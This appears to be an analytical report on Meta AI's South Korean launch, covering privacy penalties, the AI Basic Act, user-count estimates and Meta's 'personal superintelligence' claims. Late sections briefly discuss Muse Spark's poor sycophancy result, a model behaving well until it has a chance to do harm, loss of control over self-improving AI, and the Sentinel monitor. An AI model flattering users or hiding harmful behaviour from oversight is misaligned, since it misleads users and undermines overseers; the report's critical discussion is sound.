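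Korean civil society groups complained to the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) about Meta's and X's use of personal data for AI training. *Meta, X face privacy scrutiny over AI training with user data* (Lee, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the Commission was gathering preliminary facts, which could lead to a formal investigation. No outcome has been confirmed. In January 2026 the Commission published advice on opting out of AI training, listed in PIPC's *Latest Photo News*, but it covered only ChatGPT and Gemini. The omission of Meta AI means little because its Korean launch was four months away.

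If the Commission found unlawful training, it might impose more than a fine. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) noted in 2025 that the Commission had a precedent for making a company delete an AI model. That remedy would be much harder to apply to a model used around the world, and there is no sign that the Commission has considered it for Meta.

### The Commission's penalties against Meta

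The Commission has penalised Meta at least five times since 2020, mostly in cases involving consent. The penalties total about 66.5 billion won, or less than $50 million at late-2024 exchange rates.

| Date | Penalty | Main finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 6.7 billion won | Meta passed users' data to other companies' apps without consent | The Supreme Court upheld the penalty in March 2025 |
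| September 2022 | 30.8 billion won | Meta lacked proper consent to track people's activity elsewhere for advertising | The Seoul Administrative Court rejected Meta's challenge in January 2025 |
| February 2023 | 6.6 million won | Meta required users to agree to such tracking before they could sign up | No court ruling confirmed |
| July 2023 | 7.4 billion won | Meta collected data without consent for personalised ads | No court ruling confirmed |
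| November 2024 | 21.6 billion won | Meta collected sensitive data without explicit consent and made it available to advertisers | Meta removed the advertising option |

The 2022 decision is the most relevant to AI chats. The Commission examined the screens people saw when they opened an account, which Open Net Korea's *Korean PIPC decision on Meta 2022* (2024) describes in English. Facebook required users to tick a box agreeing to its data policy, with the full text in a scrolling window above it. Instagram put the details behind a "Learn more" link. The Commission found the information hard to reach and too vague, so ticking the box was not valid consent. By that reasoning, Meta would be taking a risk if it relied on a similar box as consent to use medical chats for advertising.

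Meta disputed the decision in court, but it had already backed down in a related dispute over user consent. From May 2022 it told Korean users that they had to accept a new data policy to keep using Facebook and Instagram. Seven civic groups protested, and the Commission raised concerns with senior Meta officials. In July, Meta withdrew the requirement and promised to inform users openly about important changes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Meta Ultimately Bows... Facebook and Instagram Usable Without Consent*.

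Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission fine to Meta Platforms* gives the amount of the very small penalty Meta received in February 2023. The Commission based that penalty on a Korean law that forbids a company to refuse service because someone will not provide more than the minimum necessary data. People who switched off tracking in their settings could still use Facebook and Instagram normally, so the Commission concluded that the services did not need the tracking data, The Asia Business Daily reported. The Korea Times described the 7.4 billion won penalty as an addition to the earlier ones over personalised advertising.

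The 2024 case involved the kind of information people might also reveal to an assistant. After a four-year investigation, the Commission found that Meta had collected details such as religious beliefs and same-sex relationships from about 980,000 Korean users' Facebook profiles (The Jakarta Post, 2024). ABC News' *S. Korea fines Meta $15M for illegally collecting information on Facebook users* reported that thousands of advertisers had received such data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had removed the option to target ads using sensitive information (*Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements*, The Asia Business Daily, 2025).

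On March 13, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the Personal Information Protection Commission's KRW 6.7 billion fine (Digital Policy Alert, *Supreme Court issued ruling upholding Personal Information Protection Commission's KRW 6.7 billion fine*). The ruling ended more than four years of dispute over whether the fine was lawful, and it makes the Commission's threats more credible.

Future penalties could be much larger. *개보위, 개인정보 보호체계 '예방 중심' 전환* (안, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the government described a system under which grave or repeated violations could cost a company up to 10% of its revenue. Companies that invest in security beyond their legal duties, or detect and report breaches quickly, could get reductions. The plan would also loosen some rules, making it easier in some cases to use original personal data for AI development.

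### Reviews of AI services and glasses

There is no confirmed decision by the Personal Information Protection Commission on Meta AI itself. The closest is its inspection of companies that develop or use large language models, which ran from November 2023 to March 2024 and included Meta. The Commission found that the companies generally met the basic legal requirements but had shortcomings in how they handled personal data in training material and in their human review of users' conversations. On March 27, 2024, it recommended improvements to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Naver and Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company that offers a generative AI service. The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Recommends Improvements to 6 AI Companies* describes the findings for the group as a whole, so it is unclear which problems Meta had.

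Two years later the Commission again criticised generative AI companies, for unclear privacy policies, and planned new guidance for them (The Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking*). The open questions about the medical bill are similar. A Korean user should be able to learn how long Meta keeps a photo and who may look at it without having to interpret a general policy that also covers Marketplace sales and virtual-reality headsets.

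Meta's glasses, on sale in Korea since May 2026, raise a further problem because they can record people who are not using them. In June, 박 reported that Meta had answered by pointing to a light that shows when the camera is recording and a team responsible for safeguards. The light helps only if bystanders notice it and know what it means.

The Commission's chair, Kyung Hee Song, raised the subject at a meeting of G7 privacy authorities in Paris the same month, according to PIPC (2026). On December 7 Song told reporters that glasses should have a light, sound or other signal that people nearby can recognise. Song added that once recordings reach a company's servers, the company must protect them and meet the legal requirements for sending them abroad. 안 reported that the Commission would publish guidelines on smart glasses and on AI agents by the end of the month. These guidelines will apply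 to the whole industry and are not a finding against Meta.

### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects users in Korea. For a general assistant such as Meta AI, the most relevant duties are to notify users that they are using AI, label AI-generated content, appoint a domestic representative and ensure the safety of very large models.

A company offering a generative AI service must tell users in advance that the service uses AI. The enforcement decree makes an exception where this is obvious, for example from the product's name, so an app called Meta AI probably has to do little to comply. The exception might not apply if Meta added the assistant to Instagram or Messenger in Korea, where people could mistake an automatic reply for one from a person.

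Meta must also mark what its AI generates. If a user downloads an ordinary cartoon made by Meta AI, an invisible watermark that software can detect may be enough, provided Meta tells the user that AI made it. A realistic fake video of a politician needs a label that people can notice. The duty falls on the company providing the AI, not on someone who merely uses it to make and post a picture. In its business chats, which are a separate service, Meta labels automated replies "generated by AI", according to Meta (2025). It is unconfirmed how Meta labels images or text exported from the Korean app.

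Foreign AI companies above certain size thresholds must appoint a representative in Korea to deal with the government. One threshold is annual revenue of 1 trillion won, which Meta far exceeds, so the duty very likely applies however many Koreans use Meta AI. Whether Meta has appointed a representative under this Act is unconfirmed. MLex's *Google, Meta, OpenAI among 16 firms under South Korea privacy compliance push* (2025) reported that Meta also had to make a local affiliate its privacy representative, under separate privacy rules that took effect that October. The same affiliate could perhaps do both jobs, but an appointment under one law does not automatically satisfy the other.

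The extra safety duties start at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training, and further criteria also apply. A company above the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and report to the science ministry. Meta has not published the total for Muse Spark, but its later open model allows a rough estimate. That model uses 42 billion parameters for each token. Under the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining would reach the threshold after

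10<sup>26</sup> / (6 × 42 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens

That is 400 trillion tokens, about ten times what Meta reported for Llama 4 Scout. Reinforcement learning would add to the training computation, possibly by a lot. Even so, the original Muse Spark, which Meta called small, was probably below the threshold, though Meta's larger models may reach it. The threshold counts only computation used for training, so the several copies of the model that run in Contemplating mode don't count toward it.

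Meta published risk assessments for Muse Spark that cover much of what the safety duties would require. Publishing them voluntarily is not the same as reporting to the Korean government, and the assessments do not show whether Meta considers itself subject to the duties.

The maximum fine under the Act is only 30 million won, around $20,000. A company can be fined for failing to give notice, failing to appoint a representative or ignoring a government order to correct a violation. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, so it was generally not imposing these fines in early December 2026. The Act's duties already applied, as did the privacy law, which has no such grace period for AI companies.

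### How much the assistant should know

Meta argues that an assistant becomes more useful when it knows the person it is helping. Jina Kim, the head of Meta Korea, told reporters in June that the company wanted to offer everyone a personalised AI experience, as Asia Business Daily reported. This could help with the medical bill. If the user has already described their insurance, Meta AI could point out which charges to claim and which documents to request. Without that information, it can only give general advice or ask about the insurance again.

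Regulators mainly object to how much information a company takes and what else it does with it. Song, the Commission's chair, said in December that an AI agent should access only the minimum information needed to carry out an instruction, and that going further could exceed the user's consent. By that standard, an agent asked about an insurance claim can access the user's insurance details but not a list of restaurants they liked on Instagram, even if Meta might find the list helpful for another purpose.

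The civic groups that opposed Meta's 2022 policy objected to compulsory consent, unclear explanations and transfers of personal data abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Meta, Forced Consent for Personal Data Sharing Sparks Public Complaints*. An assistant makes these problems more serious because people may tell it things they would never put in a public post. It may also repeat those things in the wrong context, as Muse Spark did in the CIMemories privacy test.

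Some security specialists doubt that Meta should hold such information. *Meta Muse AI Agent Launches* (Song, 2026), a Korea Daily article, quotes warnings about the newer Muse agent, which can handle passwords and payments. The consultant Tate Jarrow cited Meta's past handling of data. The researcher Patrick Wardle advised people not to install the app, because malicious software on a user's device might take control of an agent with so much access. Muse was not available in Korea at the time, and a chat app with fewer powers is less dangerous.

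Meta's privacy measures for Muse include encrypted password storage and an optional mode in which, the company says, even Meta cannot see what the user does. If that mode works as described, it weakens the argument that Meta needs broad access to personal data to provide personal help. Meta could let an assistant remember someone's insurance without using the conversation for training or advertising. Meta has not announced such a mode for Meta AI in Korea, where the Commission's 2023 reasoning would support making any wider use of the data optional.

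## How many people in Korea use Meta AI

There is no confirmed count of Meta AI's users in South Korea, but indirect evidence suggests the number is small. Meta AI was not among the ten most-used generative AI apps in September 2026, according to estimates by the Korean analytics company WiseApp Retail, reported in ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026). ChatGPT had 24.7 million users that month, and the tenth app had about 320,000. If WiseApp considered Meta AI for the list, the app had at most about 320,000 users four months after its launch.

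### The market in May 2026

Figures for May are unconfirmed. The closest are WiseApp's for April, which Jo (2026) reported in *One in Two People Use It"... Claude Rises Fast Amid ChatGPT's Dominance* a week after the launch. The table also includes later counts from WiseApp and from Mobile Index, a rival service run by the Korean data company IGAWorks. Figures are in millions of monthly active users, meaning people who opened the app at least once in the month. A dash means the published reports give no figure.

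| App | WiseApp, April | WiseApp, September | Mobile Index, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 23.45 | 24.70 | 18.76 |
| Gemini | 8.45 | 9.87 | – |
| Claude | 2.41 | 4.04 | 2.10 |
| Microsoft Copilot | – | 1.96 | – |
| Perplexity | 1.65 | 1.29 | 0.57 |
| Grok | 1.51 | 1.29 | – |
| A. (SK Telecom) | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Gemini Notebook | – | 0.54 | – |
| Wrtn | 0.93 | 0.38 | – |
| Genspark | – | 0.32 | – |
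| Meta AI | Not yet launched | – | – |

It is possible to make a rough estimate for ChatGPT in the launch month. Mobile Index counted 13.05 million users in October 2025 and 16.46 million in July 2026, the second figure from The Korea Times' *Google surpasses Naver in monthly active users in Korea for 1st time* (2026). Steady growth between the two would put May at about 15.7 million. The same calculation with WiseApp's April and September figures gives about 23.7 million. In May 2025, Mobile Index had counted only 10.17 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Is ChatGPT's Growth Slowing in Korea?*

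ChatGPT kept growing after Meta arrived. *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026) reports that it had 18.76 million users in October, 43.8% more than a year earlier, and that the average user spent 163 minutes in the app that month, up from 110. About 91% of people who used any AI app tracked by Mobile Index used ChatGPT, according to *챗GPT, 한국서 1800만명 넘게 쓴다…이용시간도 2배 급증* (이, 2026).

Meta therefore has to attract mostly people who already have a rival assistant on their phones. It has some chance of doing so, because many people use more than one. WiseApp's top ten apps had 30.75 million different users in September, who used about 1.5 of them on average.

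### Why the two counts differ

WiseApp put the number of ChatGPT users in September at 24.7 million. Mobile Index's October count and monthly increase of 770,000 imply a September figure of about 18 million, almost 7 million lower.

WiseApp observes a sample of Android and iPhone users, called a panel, and scales the result up to the 51.39 million people it estimates use smartphones in Korea. For example, if the panel had 10,000 members, each would represent about 5,139 people. If 4,800 of them opened ChatGPT during the month, WiseApp would estimate 24.7 million users, and if 60 opened a much smaller app, it would estimate about 308,000 for that app.

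The second estimate is much less reliable. By chance, a panel of this size might easily include 45 or 75 users of the small app instead of 60, which would change the estimate to 230,000 or 390,000. For ChatGPT, chance would usually move the estimate by no more than about half a million, or 2%. WiseApp's real panel may be larger or smaller, but unless it is very small, chance cannot explain a gap of nearly 7 million.

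More likely, the companies differ in whom they observe, how they adjust the results to match the population, or what they count as opening an app. The exact cause is unconfirmed, and the gap evidently varies by app. WiseApp's April figure for Claude was more than twice Mobile Index's 1.01 million, while their autumn figures for the A. app were almost the same. Any Mobile Index figure for Meta AI therefore couldn't be converted into a WiseApp figure by adding a fixed percentage. It would be safer to follow one company's figures over time.

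Both companies leave out use through a web browser. Someone who uses ChatGPT all day on a computer but never opens the phone app is missing from both totals, as is anyone who uses Meta AI only at meta.ai.

### Meta AI's absence from the rankings

WiseApp limited its September ranking to general-purpose conversational AI services that have their own mobile app. Meta AI seems to qualify, so it probably had fewer than about 320,000 users. But WiseApp may have classed it as an app for managing glasses, or not tracked it at all. Even if the upper limit is right, Meta AI could have had 300,000 users or 5,000.

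주 (2026), in *국내 AI앱 1위는 챗GPT…추격하는 2위는*, reported that Claude had about 280,000 new installations in August and had ranked second for five months in a row, apparently by new installations. Jo had already ranked Claude second in April, so the five months seem to include May. Meta AI, if Mobile Index tracked it, therefore probably had fewer new installations than Claude even in the month it launched, though it could still have come third.

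Revenue rankings don't show how many people in Korea use Meta AI. Sensor Tower ranked Claude second by revenue, behind ChatGPT, among generative AI apps on Korean iPhones from January 1 to June 5 (정, 2026, *앤트로픽 '클로드' 성장세, 韓 AI 앱 매출 2위⋯챗GPT 추격*). The Korean Meta AI app was free during that period, so it could have had millions of users without appearing in the ranking.

### Glasses owners who open the app

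Even a published count of the app's users would not measure how many people use the assistant, because some may use the app only for Meta's AI glasses. Meta's App Store listing describes it as the "required companion app" for the glasses, and owners use it to manage the device and import photos and videos. On Google Play, the app is named "Meta AI - Assistant & Glasses", according to the web and app analytics company Similarweb.

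Suppose 100,000 people in Korea open the app in one month, and 45,000 of them are glasses owners who only import photos or change settings. The published count would be 100,000, but only 55,000 people would have used the assistant in the app. If a mobile carrier's promotion brought in another 50,000 owners who used the app in the same way, the published count would rise to 150,000, while the number of people using the assistant in the app would stay at 55,000.

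Because the glasses reached Korea soon after the app, their owners could have made up a large share of its users almost from the start. Without a confirmed figure for sales of the glasses in Korea, there is no good way to subtract these owners from the app's user count.

### People who use the assistant in other apps

An app tracker would count use of Meta AI inside Instagram or Facebook as use of those apps, so it would understate how many people use the assistant. This probably matters little in Korea so far, since Meta has not confirmed a release of the assistant in those apps there, but it could matter a great deal later.

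Suppose the Meta AI app has 100,000 users when Meta adds the assistant to Instagram, where a million people try it. Of those, 60,000 already used the app, and 30,000 of them stop opening it. The ranking then shows the app's users falling 30% to 70,000, even though the total number of people using the assistant has risen roughly tenfold, to 1.04 million.

Gemini's users in Korea are already hard to count for a similar reason. WiseApp gives Gemini 9.87 million users, while Mobile Index put Claude second in October with only 2.1 million, which implies an even lower count for Gemini. *ChatGPT tops 18 million users in Korea* (Nam, 2026) reports Mobile Index's warning that it might miss some Gemini use because people can also reach Gemini through the Google app. *안방 위협하는 글로벌 플랫폼* (변, 2026) reports that people in the industry suspect some of this use inflates the Google app's count instead.

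The worldwide figures for Meta AI differ even more. Digital Today, citing a TechCrunch report on Sensor Tower data, said ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users and 46.4% of the assistant market at the end of May 2026, while Meta AI had less than 5%. If the shares are based on monthly users, as the figures for Gemini and Claude suggest, Meta AI had fewer than about 120 million. That is far below the billion Meta had claimed a year earlier, probably because Sensor Tower leaves out use inside Meta's other apps.

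### Instagram's audience and ChatGPT's head start

Meta AI could gain users in Korea without persuading them to install anything. Jo called its arrival a "new variable" in the market because Meta could build the assistant into services people already use. Hojeong Lee of Digital Today reported an undated WiseApp estimate of 27.58 million monthly Instagram users in Korea, more than ChatGPT has by either company's count. If 1% of them used the assistant once a month, it would have about 276,000 users, close to tenth place in the September ranking. At 10%, it would have 2.76 million and rank fourth, behind Claude.

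Threads could add to this, though its total number of Korean users is unconfirmed. In the same survey, it had 750,000 users aged 19 and under, compared with Instagram's 4.12 million. AMEET (2026) reports in *한국 이용률 80% 증가, 메타 스레드의 인기 비결을 묻다* that the time Koreans spent on Threads grew by more than 80% in a year. AI models wrote that article, and it does not name its data source, so the figure needs confirmation.

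American data offer some support for the argument. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Meta AI app's share of daily chatbot-app users in the United States rose from 15% in June to 18% in July. In Apptopia's figures for the following month, it ranked second to ChatGPT, with 17.7% to Gemini's 17.2%. But users spent only about 9.5 minutes a day in the app, compared with 22 in ChatGPT. Some may have been glasses owners importing photos, which would make the ranking less impressive and help explain the little time they spent there.

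Meta can also advertise its products to a very large audience. Its separate Muse agent passed 10 million U.S. downloads within 40 days, and Sensor Tower estimated that Meta devoted 39% of its advertising spending in early October to the app (EconoTimes, *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*, 2026). Seven-day retention was 30%, which normally means about three in ten new users were still using the app a week later. These figures are evidence that Meta can promote an app, but they don't measure Korean demand for Meta AI, since Muse was not available in Korea at the time.

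In Korea, Meta would face local companies with even larger audiences. 변 reported that KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messenger, had 48.1 million monthly users in September and Naver had 46.8 million. Naver also shows AI Briefing, a generated summary above search results, and people who get a good enough answer from it have less reason to open a chatbot. AI Briefing appeared in about 20% of Naver's integrated searches as of the first quarter, and The Korea Times reported that the company planned to double that share by the end of the year.

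Kakao has put AI features based on ChatGPT into KakaoTalk, the most popular messenger in South Korea. OpenAI also has the country's most popular chatbot app. Meta would find it hard to match either the app's popularity or the place in KakaoTalk.

The government also plans a competitor. In the summer of 2026, it promised a free Korean chatbot by the end of the year, along with an agent for more complex tasks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, acknowledged that it would have to be better than the foreign services people already pay for. Meta AI is also free, so being free would give the chatbot little advantage over it, but helping people with public services might. It is unconfirmed whether the chatbot had launched by early December.

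Korean companies' chatbot apps look like weaker competitors. Wrtn fell from 930,000 users to 380,000 between April and September, by WiseApp's count. SK Telecom's A. lost 42.5% of its users in the year to October, according to Mobile Index, even though the company can promote it to its mobile customers.

Other newcomers have grown. Gemini, which Google can promote through Android phones, grew more than tenfold in the year to April. Claude grew about twelvefold over the same period without a social network, messenger or phone operating system of its own in Korea. Jo attributed Claude's rise mainly to demand from developers and other professionals, who value its coding and its handling of long documents. Muse Spark was weak in coding at its launch, so Meta AI was poorly placed to grow in the same way.

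ChatGPT has added users since May, and there is no sign of a comparable rise for Meta AI. So far, this suggests that established habits have mattered more than Meta's potential reach. The comparison is a fair test of the separate app, but not of the assistant inside Instagram, where Meta's advantage should be greatest. If Meta adds it there, the most useful figures would be how many Koreans return to it each week and how often they ask it something. Only Meta or a direct survey of users could supply these figures.

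## What Meta means by personal superintelligence

Meta called Muse Spark, the model behind the Korean launch, the first step toward "personal superintelligence". It has used the phrase in letters, technical posts and investor calls without settling on one meaning. Most of its descriptions combine two aims: an AI far more capable than people, and an assistant that knows one person's life well.

### How the phrase changed

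Mark Zuckerberg set out the goal on July 30, 2025, in a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said the most useful kind would be one that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* pointed out that he never defined superintelligence or explained how Meta would build it.

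The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect far beyond the best humans in virtually every field. A program that only beats people at chess does not qualify. The definition does not require knowledge of any particular person, so a machine that designs drugs in a laboratory and has no individual users could meet it.

In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), held in January, Zuckerberg emphasized AI that understands people's history, interests, content and relationships. Meta introduced Muse Spark on April 8 in two posts with different emphases. In the post for general readers, Meta defined personal superintelligence as an assistant that helps people everywhere with "the things that matter most to them", a definition that sets no minimum level of ability. In the technical post, Meta wrote mostly about capability and how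 it should grow with computing power.

Meta's staff in Seoul gave the mildest description of personal superintelligence. At a press event for Meta's glasses on June 4, Jina Kim, the head of Meta Korea, said the company wanted to provide "a personalized 'superintelligence' AI experience for everyone", according to Asia Business Daily. Another Meta Korea representative spoke only of "personalized AI experiences". Almost any assistant with a memory could offer a personalised experience, though some of this wording may be the newspaper's translation.

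Zuckerberg again made his vision more ambitious that summer, first in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), and then on August 10 in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He now wrote that people would use superintelligence "beyond human capacity" within a few years to make discoveries and start businesses, and that everyone would also have an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about".

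His examples from his own life were more modest, and none requires an intellect beyond that of the best humans. His agent monitors his sleep, comments on his training and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, called this a "more domestic vision" than that of rivals building agents to automate work.

### Ability without knowledge, and the reverse

Suppose a woman in Seoul is planning a dinner for her father's seventieth birthday. He can't eat shellfish, and her sister's train arrives at seven. An assistant that surpasses every human expert but has no information about the family might book an excellent seafood restaurant for six o'clock. A much weaker assistant with access to her calendar and messages could book a suitable restaurant for half past seven.

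Later the father asks whether a new medicine is safe with his heart condition. The weaker assistant may give a dangerous answer, even if it has his full medical history. The stronger assistant is closer to Bostrom's definition, while the weaker one is closer to an assistant that "knows us deeply".

Ability can partly make up for missing personal information, since a very capable assistant would probably ask about allergies and arrival times before booking anything. But no amount of information about the family would make the weaker assistant good at cardiology. This matters because personal information is the part of the goal where Meta claims a special advantage.

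### The case for calling Muse Spark a step

Meta's argument has three premises: capability grows predictably with computing power, larger models will follow Muse Spark, and Meta has the personal context to make those models useful to each user.

For the first, Meta offered smooth curves from small models and from reinforcement learning. The curves may well be accurate, but they don't show how far away superintelligence is, because Meta has not named a score that would count as reaching it. Predictable growth can also be very expensive. If each doubling of training added three percentage points to a test score, going from 40% to 70% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much training.

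Meta's best reply is that its methods are also becoming more efficient. Zuckerberg wrote in August that a self-improving AI could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt of power. A hundredfold gain could come quickly, and in the invented example it would supply almost seven of the ten doublings without any extra electricity. But the forecast would then depend on inventions Meta has yet to make, and its April curves provide little evidence about those.

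The second premise has held up best, at least in its promise of stronger models. Meta updated Muse Spark several times and introduced Muse Wonder in October. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) quotes a statement in which Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", which implies that Muse Spark was not one.

Rivals were also improving, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1 trailed the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on a coding measure. Bostrom's standard is absolute, so a company can move toward it while trailing its rivals. Zuckerberg also said that Meta was aiming for strong models "at very low cost", a sensible priority for a company that hopes to serve billions of people. Yet he argued in his essay that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", because people want the most advanced model they can get for their money. By that reasoning,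 trailing its rivals affects whether people choose Meta's version.

The third premise has some outside support. Social Media Today called Meta "unmatched" in what it knows about its users and cited research showing that Facebook data can produce an accurate psychological profile.

A profile that is good for choosing videos may be of little help in managing a person's affairs. Meta knows which recipes someone saved on Instagram, but their insurance policy is probably in their email and their appointments in another company's calendar. Meta asks users to connect such services to its agent, which suggests that its own data is not enough. The problem is greater in Korea, where people do much of their messaging, searching and shopping through Kakao and Naver.

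Some Americans and Canadians have evidently connected these accounts, and Meta could reply that more people will once an agent is useful enough. But rivals can ask for the same access, so Meta's advantage would then depend more on users' trust than on the data it already holds.

Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the company had added an incognito mode to WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, for conversations that even Meta can't see. He did not say whether the mode was available in South Korea. The more someone uses the assistant in this mode, the less information Meta itself holds about their life.

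### The Muse agent

Meta called Muse Spark "the first step" in April, then called its Muse agent "a first step" in *Introducing Muse* (2026), the September post that launched it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described the agent as an early but big step, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

For someone selling a car, one of Meta's examples, the Meta AI assistant launched in Korea could suggest a price and draft the advertisement, but the owner would have to post it and deal with buyers. Muse can open a browser, fill in the forms and negotiate. It keeps working after the owner closes the app and returns to the owner when something changes or it needs approval.

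Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud that also stores the user's data. A separate program called Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet and can allow the action, block it or ask the user. Muse is supposed to ask the user before it sends an email or buys anything. Users can also set limits, for instance by letting it read their email but not send any.

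For payments, a Stripe service creates a single-use card number, so the shop never receives the real one. Muse also remembers details from earlier conversations. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse suggests a menu, turns a saved Instagram recipe into a shopping list and takes the guests' diets into account.

At launch, Muse ran on a version of Muse Spark, so its tools, memory and permission to act accounted for much of what was new. These are a clearer step toward a personal assistant than toward an intellect that surpasses the best humans.

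On October 21, about six weeks after the release, Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* and Veiga both reported the figure as accounts. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described them in its headline as people who had "used" the agent, which is not quite the same as setting up an account.

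One in four people who set up Muse used it every day, according to 김 (2026), *메타 AI '뮤즈' 이용자 1000만 명 돌파…저커버그, SNS 넘는 수익 모델로 '기대'*, a ZDNet Korea article that cited TechCrunch. If that applies to all 10 million accounts, Muse had about 2.5 million daily users. More than a quarter of active users shopped with it, and their average purchase was over $200.

That is strong demand for a new product, even allowing for Meta's heavy advertising, and it shows that many people will let an agent spend their money. Demand alone doesn't establish how often Muse completed a task correctly, or whether people were better off for using it.

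### Personal empowerment and automated work

In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with others in the industry, whom he did not name. He said they wanted to direct superintelligence "centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". A year later he summarized the contrast as "Invention, not automation". He predicted that personal AI would let very small companies do what large ones do now, and that employment would grow over time.

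Meta's business plans make the contrast less clear. Zuckerberg told investors in July that more than a million businesses a week were using Meta's agents to talk to customers or complete sales. People used to do much of that work. He also said there was a large opportunity to sell AI models and computing power to companies. The same technology can help a shopkeeper who could never afford staff, but it can also replace a call-centre worker, and Meta has little control over which happens more.

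In the essay, Zuckerberg mainly argues that companies should distribute superintelligence widely so that people and institutions keep one another's power in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer.

The lawyer example depends on people having roughly equal lawyers. Zuckerberg also proposed free access for everyone, with an auction for more computing power. In a lawsuit between a tenant on the free version and a property company that can outbid almost anyone, the company would again have the better lawyer. The free version could still be a great improvement for a tenant who has no lawyer today.

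People with access to Muse can choose the agent's goals, but Meta still controls the system because it runs the computers and can change the model. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the promised future as "primarily good for Meta". PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that the word "advertising" never appears in the essay, although advertising brought in $59.36 billion in one quarter and pays for the computing power.

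Zuckerberg's best answers are open models, which people can run without Meta, and a new role for Meta's independent directors, who are to approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. The directors' new role is a real concession from a chief executive, though he acknowledged in the same passage that Meta is a "founder-controlled company". The open model Meta released in October is stronger evidence, because Meta cannot take back copies that others have downloaded, but few individuals own hardware that could run a model of that size.

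Muse has no advertising, and Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its ad systems, but Meta plans to take a fee on sales that Muse completes. This creates a conflict of interest, because Meta would earn nothing from recommending the best shoes for a user if they came from a shop that pays no fee. There is no evidence that Muse favours paying shops, but the fees would test Meta's commitment to Zuckerberg's definition of alignment, which is helping people achieve "their goals, not ours".

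### Safety and dependence

Zuckerberg argued that people won't trust agents that act against their interests. He concluded that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, Meta will have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals' interests.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because people can keep using a service that flatters them or serves them badly in ways they don't notice. Muse Spark did poorly on Meta's own test of sycophancy, and a critic in Tech Policy Press doubted that any positive vision of AI could survive Meta's willingness to please users who want to make racist claims. Widespread use would probably expose many everyday failures, but would be much less likely to reveal a model that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity to do harm.

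The balance-of-power argument is also weaker for biological weapons than for lawsuits, because two good lawyers can answer each other in court, while one successful attacker could cause enormous harm before anyone develops a vaccine. Zuckerberg recommended controlling dangerous materials, approving new treatments faster and continuing to reduce the risk in the models themselves. He added that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples began to emerge, but the first clear example might be a disastrous attack.

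Zuckerberg also took seriously the fear that people could lose control of AI itself. He wrote that a self-improving AI could come to command more intelligence than everyone else combined, and proposed that people direct the "significant majority" of computing power. But he wrote that labs must let AI direct a substantial amount of that power or fall behind, and he gave no figure for how much would be safe.

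The worry about dependence has received less attention than the worry about power. In January, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that personalised answers had increased engagement in early tests. That could mean the answers were more helpful, or that some people had begun to ask the assistant about every disagreement with a friend instead of talking to the friend. There is no confirmed measurement of dependence among users of Meta AI or Muse.

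The approvals that are supposed to keep users in control pose a related problem. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start agreeing by reflex. Muse therefore asks for approval mainly on sensitive actions, so users have to trust Muse and Sentinel with the rest.

### What would count as progress

Meta could test its claim about capability by publishing a forecast before training a larger model and letting outsiders measure the result. Accurate forecasts over several generations of models would support the first premise. Outscoring leading experts in medicine, law, science and many other fields would be evidence of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Gains that shrank faster than Meta forecast, or stayed confined to a few subjects such as coding, would count against the claim.

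Zuckerberg said in July that daily use of Meta AI had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt the assistant around Muse Spark. That increase doesn't establish whether the assistant is "personal" in Meta's sense, because people also use entertaining or habit-forming products every day.

A better test would compare the same model with and without access to personal data. Meta could ask volunteers to set practical goals, such as cutting a phone bill or sleeping more regularly, then connect Muse to the email and calendars of a randomly chosen half. If the connected group reached 60% of its goals after three months and the other group reached 45%, that would be good evidence that personal context helps. If both groups reached 45% and the connected group only spent more time with Muse, the test would show that personal context increased use, but not that it helped people reach their goals.
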